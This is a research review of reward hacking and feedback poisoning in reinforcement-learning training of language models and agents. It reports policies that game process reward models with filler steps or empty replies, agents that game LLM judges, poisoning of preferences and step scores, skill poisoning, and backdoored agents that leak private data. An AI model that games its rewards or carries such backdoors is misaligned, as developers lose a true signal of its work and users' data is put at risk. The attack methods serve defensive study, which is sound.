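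In an earlier experiment, described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward was a success label plus the sum of the step scores from a process reward model (PRM). The model's solutions filled up with very short steps. In one, "Understand pattern." scored 0.98 and "Solve." scored 0.93, though neither did any mathematics. As the solutions grew longer, some steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each one added to the total. One solution received a total reward of about 146, although no step could score more than 1. The resulting model was less accurate than one trained on the success label alone.

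### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

Besides adding filler, a policy can exploit summed scores by writing only the kinds of steps that score well. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with a PRM that scored preparatory thinking higher than the calculations that followed, many of which contained mistakes. When the step scores were summed, the model learned to write out its thinking and never solve the problem. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

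They then based the reward on the lowest step score. Additional good steps can't raise a minimum, so padding no longer helps. Training remained stable for more than 200 updates, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from outcome labels. But around update 270, the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing. The PRM scores steps from left to right, with no information about whether another step will follow. It can therefore give "Thank you." a high score as an error-free first step, even when that is the entire response and solves nothing.

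The time before such a failure varies widely. When *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same minimum-based method with a conventionally trained PRM, training collapsed in fewer than 50 updates for a 7-billion-parameter policy and after several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

### Tests under increasing pressure

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested process reward models (PRMs) for mathematics by first editing existing solutions, then searching for inputs that raised the scores of flawed solutions, and finally training a policy on the scores. Two of the PRMs, Skywork models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success after each step, so the team used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, is designed to find the first wrong step, so the team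 used the lowest step score.

For the first level, GPT-4o edited solutions in eight ways. Four of the edits, such as rephrasing, kept the reasoning intact and should not have affected the score. The other four broke the match between question and solution or damaged the reasoning, and should have lowered the score substantially. The table shows the average change in score for the two 7-billion-parameter models, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

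| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Paired with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored changes of style, but they often missed serious faults, and not the same ones. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as better than Qwen at noticing a swapped question, which doesn't fit these averages. Either way, many solutions to the wrong question kept high scores.

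At the second level, an automatic search looked for short additions that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The average score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same addition raised that model's average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, so the effect was not specific to the original eight. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and Qwen's fell from 0.66 to 0.44.

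Qwen's resistance probably comes from taking the minimum step score. An addition that raises one step's score doesn't help while another step still scores low. A flawed solution has at least one step that deserves a low score, and the search had to leave such steps in place. But the test covered only eight solutions and the final score was below the starting score, so the search may also have worked badly on this model.

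The third level removed that restriction. Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on the 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. The policy wrote the whole solution, so it could leave out any step that might score low. With the Qwen PRM, it learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because the reward was the lowest step score, a reply with a single harmless sentence earned that sentence's score. The reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 updates, and accuracy fell to zero.

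With the smaller Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the reward increase depended on wording.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average PRM score |
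|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely affected the larger Skywork model at the first level, so the drop suggests that the policy had learned particular wording that the PRM overrated. Accuracy was close to zero, so much of the other 57% probably came from content that the PRM also overrated rather than from better mathematics.

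This was hard to predict from the first level, because a PRM's scores can change little under the particular ways GPT-4o rephrases a solution and still change a lot in response to phrases that only a policy under training would discover.

The training experiment was a severe test. The policy was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had few legitimate ways to raise its score. One year's AIME papers contain 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% is about one solved problem. The reward also had no outcome label to penalise wrong answers. A stronger policy might have learned some mathematics before it learned to exploit the PRM, as Cheng and colleagues' policy did.

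### Exploits that follow from the reward formula

The formula that turns judgments into a reward can also create exploits. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems using several such formulas. Their judge was a language model that explains and marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They found three patterns of exploitation.

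*Appended solutions* appeared when the reward was the verdict alone, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The policy attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the judge evaluated the added problem and gave a 1. Within 50 to 100 updates, the training reward reached its maximum and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. This worked because the reward depended on one verdict about the whole text, and nothing required that text to contain only a single answer to the original problem. The policy also fooled a judge that gave only a verdict, without marking steps, but this took until about update 400.

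Rahman and colleagues stopped this exploit by giving no reward to responses with more than one answer or with text after the answer. They kept these rules when they added step scores to the reward.

*Step inflation* followed from the formula

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The policy could raise the first term by splitting easy operations into many correct steps. With two wrong steps, a 19-step solution has a correct share of 0.895, while a 39-step version of it has a share of 0.949. The reward rises by only 0.02, but that is enough to determine the update when all solutions in a group have the same verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the policy used 19 steps on a problem after 80 updates and 39 steps on the same problem after 270 updates, spreading simple additions over several lines. This formula produced the lowest accuracy of the four tested.

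Another formula also led to longer solutions, but for a different reason. It gives each step an advantage based on the verdict, then sets that advantage to zero for correct steps in failed solutions and wrong steps in successful ones. As solutions grew longer, the judge caught fewer of the wrong steps. Most wrong steps in successful solutions therefore kept their positive advantage, and the correction had little effect. Without a penalty for extra steps, the step count grew throughout training. The formula is still promising because it gave the best accuracy of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks.

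The third pattern, *collapse to one step*, came from dividing each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a K-step solution earns 1/K, and a wrong one earns −1/K. The algorithm then compares each step's score with the mean score for all steps in the group.

Suppose one correct solution has a single step and another has four. The single step gets a reward of 1, and each of the four gets 0.25. The mean reward is 0.4, so the single step normalises to +1.79 and each of the other four to −0.45. Because a step also receives the values of all later steps, the first step of the longer solution gets −1.79. The update therefore encourages the one-step solution and discourages the four-step one, even though all five steps are correct, and the policy learned to put its entire solution into one step.

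Cheng and colleagues saw the same collapse with a different formula, which compared the rewards with a per-step average and so penalised solutions with more steps.

A policy can still learn from a PRM. Rahman and colleagues' policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks when trained with the format rules in place and the verdict as the only reward, compared with 43.9% when trained on recorded answers.

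### Evidence from agents that use tools

The training results from Gao to Rahman all come from mathematics, where adding a step takes almost no effort. A tool call takes time and may fail, which makes some filler harder to produce, but many calls are quick and harmless, such as reading a document or rerunning a test.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a case in which an LLM judge checks whether an agent has repeatedly tried to fix a fault and test the result. The agent can satisfy this criterion by running the same test command several times without fixing anything, because the judge looks for outward signs of persistence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) notes a similar habit in policies trained on mathematics, which learn to repeat early steps that earn partial credit.

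A fixed rule can have the same problem as a judge. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents on tasks that need several tool calls, and part of the reward measures how many of the reference calls the agent has made. Alone, this part would encourage an agent to make as many different calls as possible, since extra calls can only increase the number of matches. The full reward includes a penalty for excess calls. The matching part also ignores the values in a call. If the reference for the kettle request is a refund with an order number and an amount, rollout B's refund of $14 counts as a match, just as the correct refund of $40 would.

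An agent can also exploit a reward by doing less. *S1-VL* (2026) trains a model that answers scientific questions about images and can use tools to crop them. The first version of the reward gave a perfect tool score to attempts with no tool calls, while each crop added a check that the attempt could fail. The policy stopped using tools. This resembles the collapse into an empty opening sentence, because in both cases the scorer checked for mistakes and the policy avoided actions where it could make them. *S1-VL* ended the behaviour by adding a flat bonus for attempts with at least one tool call.

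The evidence from agents is more limited than the evidence from mathematics. The trailer study and *S1-VL* report exploitation that developed during training, while the other two cases mainly explain why a particular reward would encourage it. No study of agents has yet included a test comparable to Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test, which measured how much of a reward increase came from style.

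### Whether density itself causes hacking

Many of these failures don't require a separate reward for each step. Tiwari and colleagues reduced the PRM's scores to one number per attempt, either the last score or the lowest, and the policy still exploited it. The appended solutions fooled a scorer that gave a single verdict, much as a policy can fool a judge of outcomes. In these cases the failures came from an unreliable scorer.

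Dense feedback can also resist exploitation when its source is reliable. With the progress rewards of Ma and colleagues, for example, an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly switching the same alarm off and on, because undoing the work subtracts as much reward as doing it added.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared credit for the fraction of tests passed with all-or-nothing credit in a coding experiment and found negligible differences in reward hacking. The comparison did not cover step scoring, because partial credit still scores the outcome.

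Gao and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of step scores. Besides the PRM, they tried a learned model that scored only the complete solution, and added its score to the same success label. Training went much as it did with the success label alone, without the many short steps seen with the PRM. But the PRM's scores were summed without a limit, while the outcome model could add only one score per solution, so the difference could be due to the missing limit as much as to the number of scores.

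The formulas of Rahman and colleagues allow a better comparison because the judge, the policy and the format rules stayed the same. Training was stable when the reward depended only on the verdict. Adding step scores led the policy to raise or lower the number of steps, depending on the formula, unless a penalty prevented it. Step scores gave the policy something new to exploit even though the judge was no less accurate. How much this matters for agents remains uncertain, since an agent can't always split or merge its tool calls as freely as a model can divide up a calculation.

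## How outsiders can corrupt step feedback

During training, a policy drifts towards behaviours that scoring errors happen to reward. An outsider can exploit this by choosing a behaviour and trying to create a scoring error that favours it. How much step scores help the attacker depends on four things a developer can measure: how many values reach the learner, how precisely one false value targets a behaviour, how many parties contribute to the scorer's input, and how much the tampering changes the recorded success rate.

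### One false score in the refund example

Suppose an outside firm supplies the step scores for the kettle request, and an attacker with access to the firm's systems wants agents to refund too little, as in rollout B. At the refund step, the scorer gives 1 if the agent repeated the amount to the customer and waited for agreement before paying, and 0 otherwise. None of the four agents did this, so the correct scores are all 0. Because the scores are equal, they don't change the four refund steps' outcome advantages of +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

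The attacker changes B's score to 1. The scores 0, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so B's score normalises to +1.5. With a process-reward weight λ of 0.5, the advantage of B's refund step becomes

−0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.25

The update now makes the $14 refund more likely, although all four outcome labels are correct. In each of the other rollouts, the refund step's advantage falls by 0.25, and all other steps keep their old advantages. After normalisation, a false score of 0.01 would have had the same effect as a score of 1.

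If the attacker instead flips B's outcome label to success, the group's labels become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and all four of B's steps get an advantage of +0.87. This encourages the $14 refund more strongly than the false step score did, but it also encourages everything else B did and lowers A's advantage from +1.5 to +0.87. The group's recorded success rate rises from 25% to 50%.

Neither change would do much by itself, because the policy will issue other $14 refunds that the scorer marks correctly. Suppose a share q of these refunds, all in groups like this one, get the false step score. Their average advantage is

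−0.5 · (1 − q) + 0.25 · q = −0.5 + 0.75 · q

which is positive only if q exceeds two thirds. With flipped outcome labels the threshold is about 37%, so an attacker who pays for each false value would do better to flip outcomes. Either attacker can keep the total number small by choosing a rare situation, such as refunds for one seller's products.

A lower λ helps in this group, since a single false score can't outweigh the outcome advantage of −0.5 when λ is below one third. But in a group without any success, where step scores are most useful, there is no outcome advantage to offset the false score, so it would encourage B's refund at any positive λ.

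An accurate scorer also gives some protection. If it checks the amount instead, the correct scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and B's refund starts at −0.75. One false score then raises it only to −0.07. To raise it to +0.25, the attacker also has to change A's score from 1 to 0. A seller could cause both errors at once by putting a false price of $14 on a product page the scorer consults.

### Measuring the attack surface

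The table applies the four measures to the original example, assuming that a program compares the final database with the correct result and an LLM judge scores the steps.

| Measure | Outcome labels only | Outcome labels and step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Values that reach the learner | 4 | 20 |
| B's steps that one false value encourages | All four | Only the refund |
| Who can influence the scorer's inputs | Task designers, the policy and anyone who can write to the shop's records | The same parties, plus the author of the judge's instructions and anyone whose text the judge reads |
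| Effect of one false value on the group's recorded success rate | Rises from 25% to 50% | None |

The number of step scores grows with the length of the task. A group of 32 rollouts with 40 steps each has 32 outcome labels and 1,280 step scores. More scores give an attacker more places to interfere, but each one controls less of the update, so the count alone overstates the danger. It is also a poor guide to the danger from someone who takes over the judge and can change every score.

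Precision matters most to an attacker who wants to change one behavior and leave the rest of the policy intact. The attacker can falsify a step score to reward a single action, even in an attempt that should fail, whereas flipping the pass-or-fail label to reward that action would reward the whole attempt.

How many people can corrupt the feedback depends more on its source than on how finely it divides an attempt. The judge in *OpenClaw-RL*, for example, reads whatever users and tools send back after each turn. If an LLM judge also assigns the outcome label after reading the full trajectory, the same people can try to influence both the step scores and the label. If a program computes the step scores from acceptance checks, adding those scores may not let anyone new influence the feedback.

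A flipped label always changes the recorded success rate, but the change can be too small to notice. In a batch of 512 attempts with a 25% success rate, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 1.9 percentage points, and five flipped failures would raise it by only one point. A developer who kept the final databases could still rerun the comparison and find the flipped labels. Rerunning an LLM judge is less conclusive because the judge may give a different score the second time.

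Outcome labels can also reveal false step scores later. If the policy learns to refund $14, more of its attempts will fail, and correctly computed labels will show those failures. The tampering stays hidden for longer if it promotes something the outcome check doesn't cover, such as sending a copy of each receipt to an outside address, because the refund and the final database are still correct.

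### The attacker's cost over a training run

Theoretical work on *reward poisoning* mainly examines how an attacker's total tampering grows with the number of attempts. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study an attacker placed between a learner and its environment for T attempts. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can change the reward the learner receives for a step or replace the learner's action before the environment carries it out. The attacker tries to make the learner adopt a *target policy*. They measure tampering as the total size of the reward changes plus the number of replaced actions.

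An attacker can limit the amount of tampering by leaving feedback on the target policy's actions unchanged and making all other actions look worse. The attacker then has to tamper only when the learner tries one of those other actions, which becomes rare once the target policy looks best. Rangi and colleagues consider learners whose total loss from imperfect choices grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of attempts. They show that the total tampering in a successful attack can grow at the same rate. If that total were exactly √T, it would be 100 for 10,000 attempts and 1,000 for a million, so longer training would reduce the average tampering per attempt from 0.01 to 0.001.

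Whether false rewards are enough depends on the range of rewards the learner accepts. The proof uses a small example in which an agent starts in place 1 and makes two decisions. Staying in place 1 earns 0.25, moving to place 2 earns 1, and staying in place 2 earns 0.6. The attacker wants the agent to always stay where it is, which earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Suppose the agent moves first and then stays. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the reward for moving no further than 0 and has to leave the 0.6 for staying, because staying is the target action. The agent still earns 0.6 in total, which is more than 0.5, so the attack fails. If negative rewards were possible, a reward of −0.2 for moving would reduce the total to 0.4, and the attack would succeed.

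Rangi and colleagues conclude that when rewards have fixed limits, an attacker who only changes rewards or only replaces actions is not guaranteed to succeed. An attacker who does both always succeeds, using total manipulation of order √T. Without limits on the rewards, changing them is enough, with the same order of manipulation, even if the attacker doesn't know the environment in advance.

The impossibility result assumes that the attacker never changes the reward for a target action. Without this restriction, an attacker could succeed in the two-place example by, for instance, raising the reward for staying in place 1 to 0.35. But the learner would then stay there in nearly every attempt, and the attacker would have to change the reward each time, so the total amount of manipulation would grow in proportion to T.

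Poisoning a language-model agent's feedback is closest to the case where rewards are bounded and the attacker can't replace the agent's actions, since step scores usually have a fixed range and someone who misleads a judge usually can't act for the agent. That range protects the learner less if the algorithm normalises the scores. The theorems assume finitely many states and a learner with a proven bound on its losses, and GRPO training of a language model doesn't clearly meet either condition.

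### Tasks that resist false rewards

The two-place example shows that some tasks resist this kind of attack. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which tasks resist it within a class called linear Markov decision processes. In these, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state, and the reward and the probability of each possible next state are linear functions of the features. They assume the attacker knows the environment and can change the reward of any step, but can't replace actions.

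Their test looks for a false reward function that makes the target action better than every alternative by some margin ε in every state the target policy reaches. The function must leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and keep its parameters within a fixed size. Let ε* be the largest margin that any such function achieves. If ε* is positive, an attack can succeed with a total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If ε* is zero or negative, the tampering must grow in proportion to the number of attempts, even against a standard learner with no special defences. In the example of Rangi and colleagues, ε* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

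The features themselves can also make a learner resistant to some attacks. Suppose an agent can refund $14, $27 or $40, and the learner assumes that reward is a straight-line function of the amount. An attacker can make the $14 or $40 refund look best, but never the $27 refund, because its predicted reward always lies between those of the other two.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers first trained a model to find features that make each one approximately linear. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the agent learned the attacker's intended behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases. When it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88% to 93% of cases, so roughly one in ten apparently safe cases was vulnerable.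 The prediction could also change when the researchers trained a new set of features for the same task. A developer can therefore use the test to assess the features a particular learner uses, but not to declare the task itself safe.

Neither theory compares step feedback with episode feedback. The attacker changes individual step rewards in both, and neither includes a learner that receives only a total for each attempt. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues cover tasks with one step, but these differ from long attempts that receive a single score.

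The two-place example suggests that coarser feedback can be easier to corrupt. Suppose the learner receives only the total reward for an attempt, and the attacker may change that total whenever the agent has deviated from the target policy. The attacker can then report 0 for moving and staying, which is less than the 0.5 for staying twice, so the attack succeeds. With step rewards it failed because the attacker could not change the 0.6, but that reward is now part of a total the attacker can change.

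### Poisoned preferences

Before the policy's training begins, an outsider can also corrupt the data used to train a learned scorer. Much of this data consists of human preferences between two responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these preferences and then scores the policy's responses.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as one of the annotators. The attacker adds a secret trigger word to some prompts and marks the more harmful response as better. The goal is to create a backdoor, so that the chatbot behaves safely until someone uses the trigger. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering part of an existing harmlessness dataset and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

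Poisoning 0.5% of the preferences, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, its accuracy at ranking safe responses above harmful ones fell from 75% to 44%. Without the trigger, accuracy barely changed even with 10% of the preferences poisoned, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary examples would have found nothing wrong.

Passing the backdoor on to the chatbot was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the preferences, or roughly 2,100 conversations. During reinforcement learning, the attacker can't choose the responses or score them directly. The attack also relied on developers reusing the poisoned prompts at that stage. Fewer poisoned preferences were enough when training lasted longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

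Each of these preferences covered a whole response, and the trigger limited the effect to certain prompts, so an attacker can target a behaviour precisely without step scores. The gap between 0.5% and 5% also matters for step scorers that learn from human labels, because corrupting a scorer does not necessarily corrupt the policy that learns from it.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on a fixed set of preferences, a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an attacker who can read the whole dataset and flip existing labels but can't add anything. They analyse a simple policy in which a weighted sum of features determines how likely each response is. For this type of policy, flipping a given label shifts the training gradient by the same vector whatever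 the policy's current weights are. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to the shift required for the desired policy.

This gives a condition under which no attack with K flips can reach the desired policy exactly:

‖g‖² > B² · (K + μ · K · (K − 1))

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the required shift and B is the size of the largest shift from a single flip. The number μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar vectors line up. If ‖g‖ is 3 and B is 1, the attacker needs at least nine flips when the vectors point in unrelated directions (μ = 0). When some of them line up perfectly (μ = 1), the condition rules out only attacks with fewer than three flips. Datasets with many similar comparisons may therefore be easier to poison.

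Yang and colleagues tested their attack on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. They selected seven labels to flip, calculated the resulting policy, and used two search methods to find the flips that lead to it. Both methods found all seven. The retrained policy was 0.012 away from the intended policy and 0.224 away from the policy trained on clean data. But the seven flips made up 14% of the data, and the researchers had chosen a policy they knew seven flips could produce. The experiment confirms the theory on a small scale but shows little about how many flips an attacker would need to produce a harmful policy of their own choice.

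*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who knows the environment and adds new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. According to Yang and colleagues, the number of new pairs needed grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues also find that as the attacker's target policy gets further from the reference policy that training started with, DPO increasingly tends to stay closer to the reference than RLHF does.

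In the RLHF setting of Nika and colleagues, each comparison covers two whole trajectories, but the reward model values a trajectory as a discounted sum of step rewards. A false judgment about a trajectory can therefore change the rewards of its individual steps. The same is true of OPRL, which derives step scores from ranked trajectories. Falsifying a trajectory judgment is less precise than falsifying a step score, because the learner determines how the effect is divided among the steps.

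### Altered sequences

Attackers can also change the recorded behaviour a policy learns from without changing the rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed collection of recorded attempts, which may come from many contributors. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) simulates a contributor who slightly alters some recorded states and actions so that rare sequences of behaviour disappear from the data.

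In tests on four control tasks, an attacker altered 1% of the data for each task and limited each change to 5% of the original value. The trained agents' average reward fell by 83%, or by 90% when the attacker could also use features that a trained agent had extracted from the data. An attacker who could see only 1% of the dataset still reduced the reward by 70% in one test. A standard anomaly detector did little better on the poisoned data than on clean data.

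The attack also worked on agents that learn by imitating recorded actions and ignore rewards. Its effect therefore doesn't depend on corrupting a score, and a developer who protects only the reward channel would miss it.

One experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to comparing different kinds of feedback. They applied the attack with the same 1% budget to two versions of a learning algorithm, one that looks one step ahead when estimating an action's value and one that looks five steps ahead.

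| Version | Reward, clean data | Reward, poisoned data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 3,132 | 438 | 86% |
| Five steps ahead | 3,296 | 297 | 91% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that algorithms are more vulnerable the more they rely on information about sequences. Their evidence is limited to a five-point difference between two versions of one algorithm in one task. Both versions received a reward for every step, so the experiment didn't vary the feedback. If the pattern does extend to feedback, learners trained on outcome labels would probably be more vulnerable, because a learner that gets one label per attempt has to relate it to the whole sequence.

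### Trajectories that keep their outcome

An attacker who wants the success rate to look normal can alter the steps of a trajectory and leave its outcome unchanged. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, using systems that learn by writing instructions rather than updating a model's weights. In such a system, a language model reads records of past attempts and writes a *skill*, a file of instructions that agents follow in later tasks.

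The attacker in their tests is an ordinary contributor of records who can read the existing skill but can't edit it or see other people's records. In each altered record, the attacker keeps the original task and its success or failure, but adds an unwanted behaviour and makes it look relevant to the result. The attack succeeds if the new skill recommends the behaviour. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for four kinds of damage: leaking confidential data, deleting source files, downloading software from an untrusted source and disabling security checks.

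When three of the 30 records were altered, the attack succeeded in 546 of 600 trials (91%) on SkillClaw, which combines records from many users. The rate ranged from 70% to 100% depending on which language model wrote the skill. On Trace2Skill, which analyses each record separately before combining the lessons, the attack succeeded in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%).

The number of altered records that were consistent with each other mattered more than their share of the total. In smaller tests on SkillClaw, the attack succeeded in 5 of 25 trials with one altered record among 30, in 21 with two, and in all 25 with three. With three altered records among 100, it still succeeded in 22 of 25. Skill-writing systems have to ignore one-off events and learn from what recurs, and two similar records can be enough to look like a pattern.

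The attack also succeeded less often when the same behaviour appeared in the records without a clear role in the result. It then worked in only 8 or 11 of 25 trials, depending on how the researchers inserted the behaviour. The attack therefore worked largely by corrupting credit assignment, leading the model to attribute a success to the wrong step or a failure to that step's absence.

Agents with a poisoned spreadsheet skill still did slightly better than agents without a skill, fully solving 20% of 100 tasks compared with 18%. The comparison didn't include a clean version of the skill, so it can't show whether poisoning reduced performance. But it suggests that a developer who checked only for a collapse in task success would have missed the poisoning.

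Chen and colleagues limit their claims to the text of the skills. They did not run the unwanted behaviours or train a model's weights, and they switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks, which might have caught some of the poisoned skills. In GRPO training, the policy generates its own rollouts, so an outsider can't simply contribute finished ones. The attack would apply more directly where developers train on recorded trajectories from many sources.

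A similar mistake by an LLM judge could still affect GRPO. Suppose two agents both issue the correct $40 refund, and one also sends the receipt to an outside address. An outcome label gives both the same reward, so it doesn't favour sending the receipt. If a judge credits this step with contributing to the success, its score makes the step more likely, even though every outcome label is correct.

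### What a fair comparison would require

None of these studies holds the attacker's budget fixed and varies only how fine-grained the feedback is. Such an experiment would train the same policy on the same tasks, once with outcome labels alone and once with step scores added, and expose both training runs to the same attacker.

The result could depend on how the experimenters define the budget. If they measure it by the number of false values, outcome labels may be the easier target. In the refund example, a flipped label raises the advantage of B's refund by 1.37, compared with 0.75 for a false step score.

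A judge that scores every step may be more exposed than a pass-or-fail check, if exposure is measured by the number of texts or systems that an attacker controls. A seller's false price on one product page could mislead the judge about every refund for that product, but it would not affect a program that compares the final database with a protected record of the correct result. This difference would largely disappear if the outcome were scored by a judge that reads the same page.

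They could also require the attacker to leave every recorded outcome unchanged. That would rule out flipping labels, so the attacker would have to manipulate the step scores.

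## How pass-or-fail labels are exploited

Training on outcome labels alone would prevent attackers from manipulating step scores, but it isn't always safer. Even a correct outcome label doesn't penalise a harmful step that leaves the result unchanged, and an LLM judge may pass an attempt that accomplished nothing.

### Harmful steps in successful attempts

Suppose in rollout A the agent issues the right refund and also sends a copy of the receipt to an outside address. A still passes, so the update encourages both actions equally, with +1.5 each.

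If a habit that contributes nothing is equally common in successes and failures, training over many groups of attempts neither strengthens nor weakens it. If the habit is more common in successes, training strengthens it.

This can happen by accident. Suppose an agent learned a careful way of handling refunds from recorded attempts that also happened to include sending receipts. It uses this method half the time and succeeds in 60% of those attempts, compared with 20% for its other method. The overall success rate is 40% and the standard deviation is 0.49, so every step of the careful method, including sending the receipt, gets an average advantage of (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.49 = +0.41.

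In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether outcome-only training removes harmful behaviour that an agent has already learned. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 recorded attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, plus 200 poisoned attempts in which the agent sends private data to an attacker's server when a certain trigger appears. They then trained the model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks without the trigger, using outcome labels as the only reward.

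| Stage | Tasks completed | Data leaked when the trigger appears |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent became better at its job and kept the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that an outcome-only reward provides no signal against hidden behaviour of this kind. They are right, but step scores would probably have failed here too. Without the trigger, nothing prompted the agent to leak data during training, so even a perfect step scorer would have had nothing to penalise. In a separate test, they continued training backdoored models on clean recorded attempts, without any rewards, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. The experiment with outcome rewards is good evidence that a backdoor can survive while the success rate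 rises, but it doesn't show that outcome labels preserve backdoors better than other feedback does.

If the trigger had appeared during training, the effect of an outcome label would have depended on the type of harm. An agent can leak data and still finish its task, so outcome labels wouldn't discourage leaking. In another test, the trigger made a web-browsing agent leave for an attacker's website in 69% of cases, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Outcome labels would discourage this behaviour, because an agent that leaves the shop's website can't finish an order there.

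### Planted text in correct answers

An outsider who can supply answers for training can deliberately pair unwanted content with success. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied this in decentralised GRPO, where several participants share the work of generating answers. Each participant has its own copy of a model, exchanges answers with the others as plain text, checks them against the known results and trains on all of them. In the attack, a dishonest participant submits correct answers with unwanted content added.

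In one version, four participants each supply three of the 12 answers to a problem. Suppose the dishonest participant's three answers are all correct, along with three of the nine honest ones. Half the answers pass, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.96 and each wrong one gets −0.96. The text planted in the dishonest participant's answers always gets +0.96, while the honest answers average −0.32. The update therefore makes the planted text more likely, although it had nothing to do with the answers being correct.

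Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The dishonest participant supplied a quarter of the answers. An irrelevant phrase spread to almost all of the honest participants' answers within about 40 updates. A false equation, planted where it didn't affect the final result, spread to about 90% of their answers. In a programming task, code that loaded a software library chosen by the attacker spread to just over half. The fourth attack used long but correct answers and more than doubled the length of the honest participants' answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

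Control of the comparison group mattered more than the attacker's share of the answers. The attack failed with a very small share of dishonest answers when participants divided up the answers to each problem, but it succeeded with a small share of the problems when one participant supplied every answer to a problem.

Would step scores have stopped this? Blagoev and colleagues think not, because existing step scores check for particular features of a step and don't evaluate every word. They didn't test that claim, and a scorer with instructions to penalise irrelevant text might well have caught the planted phrase. The defence they did test keeps a single value per answer:

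reward = outcome label × judge's verdict

The verdict is 0 if an LLM judge finds anything malicious in the answer and 1 otherwise, so a correct answer with planted text gets no reward. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, this stopped the irrelevant phrase and the attacker's library. The false equation spread until about update 50, and then the models unlearned it. The long answers still passed the check because they contained nothing wrong.

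The judge also wrongly rejected a quarter of the good solutions in a separate check, so honest work would have lost its reward. When it gave its verdict without reasoning first, it accepted 95% of the good solutions, up from 75%, but it also accepted 86% of solutions with the planted phrase, up from about 4%.

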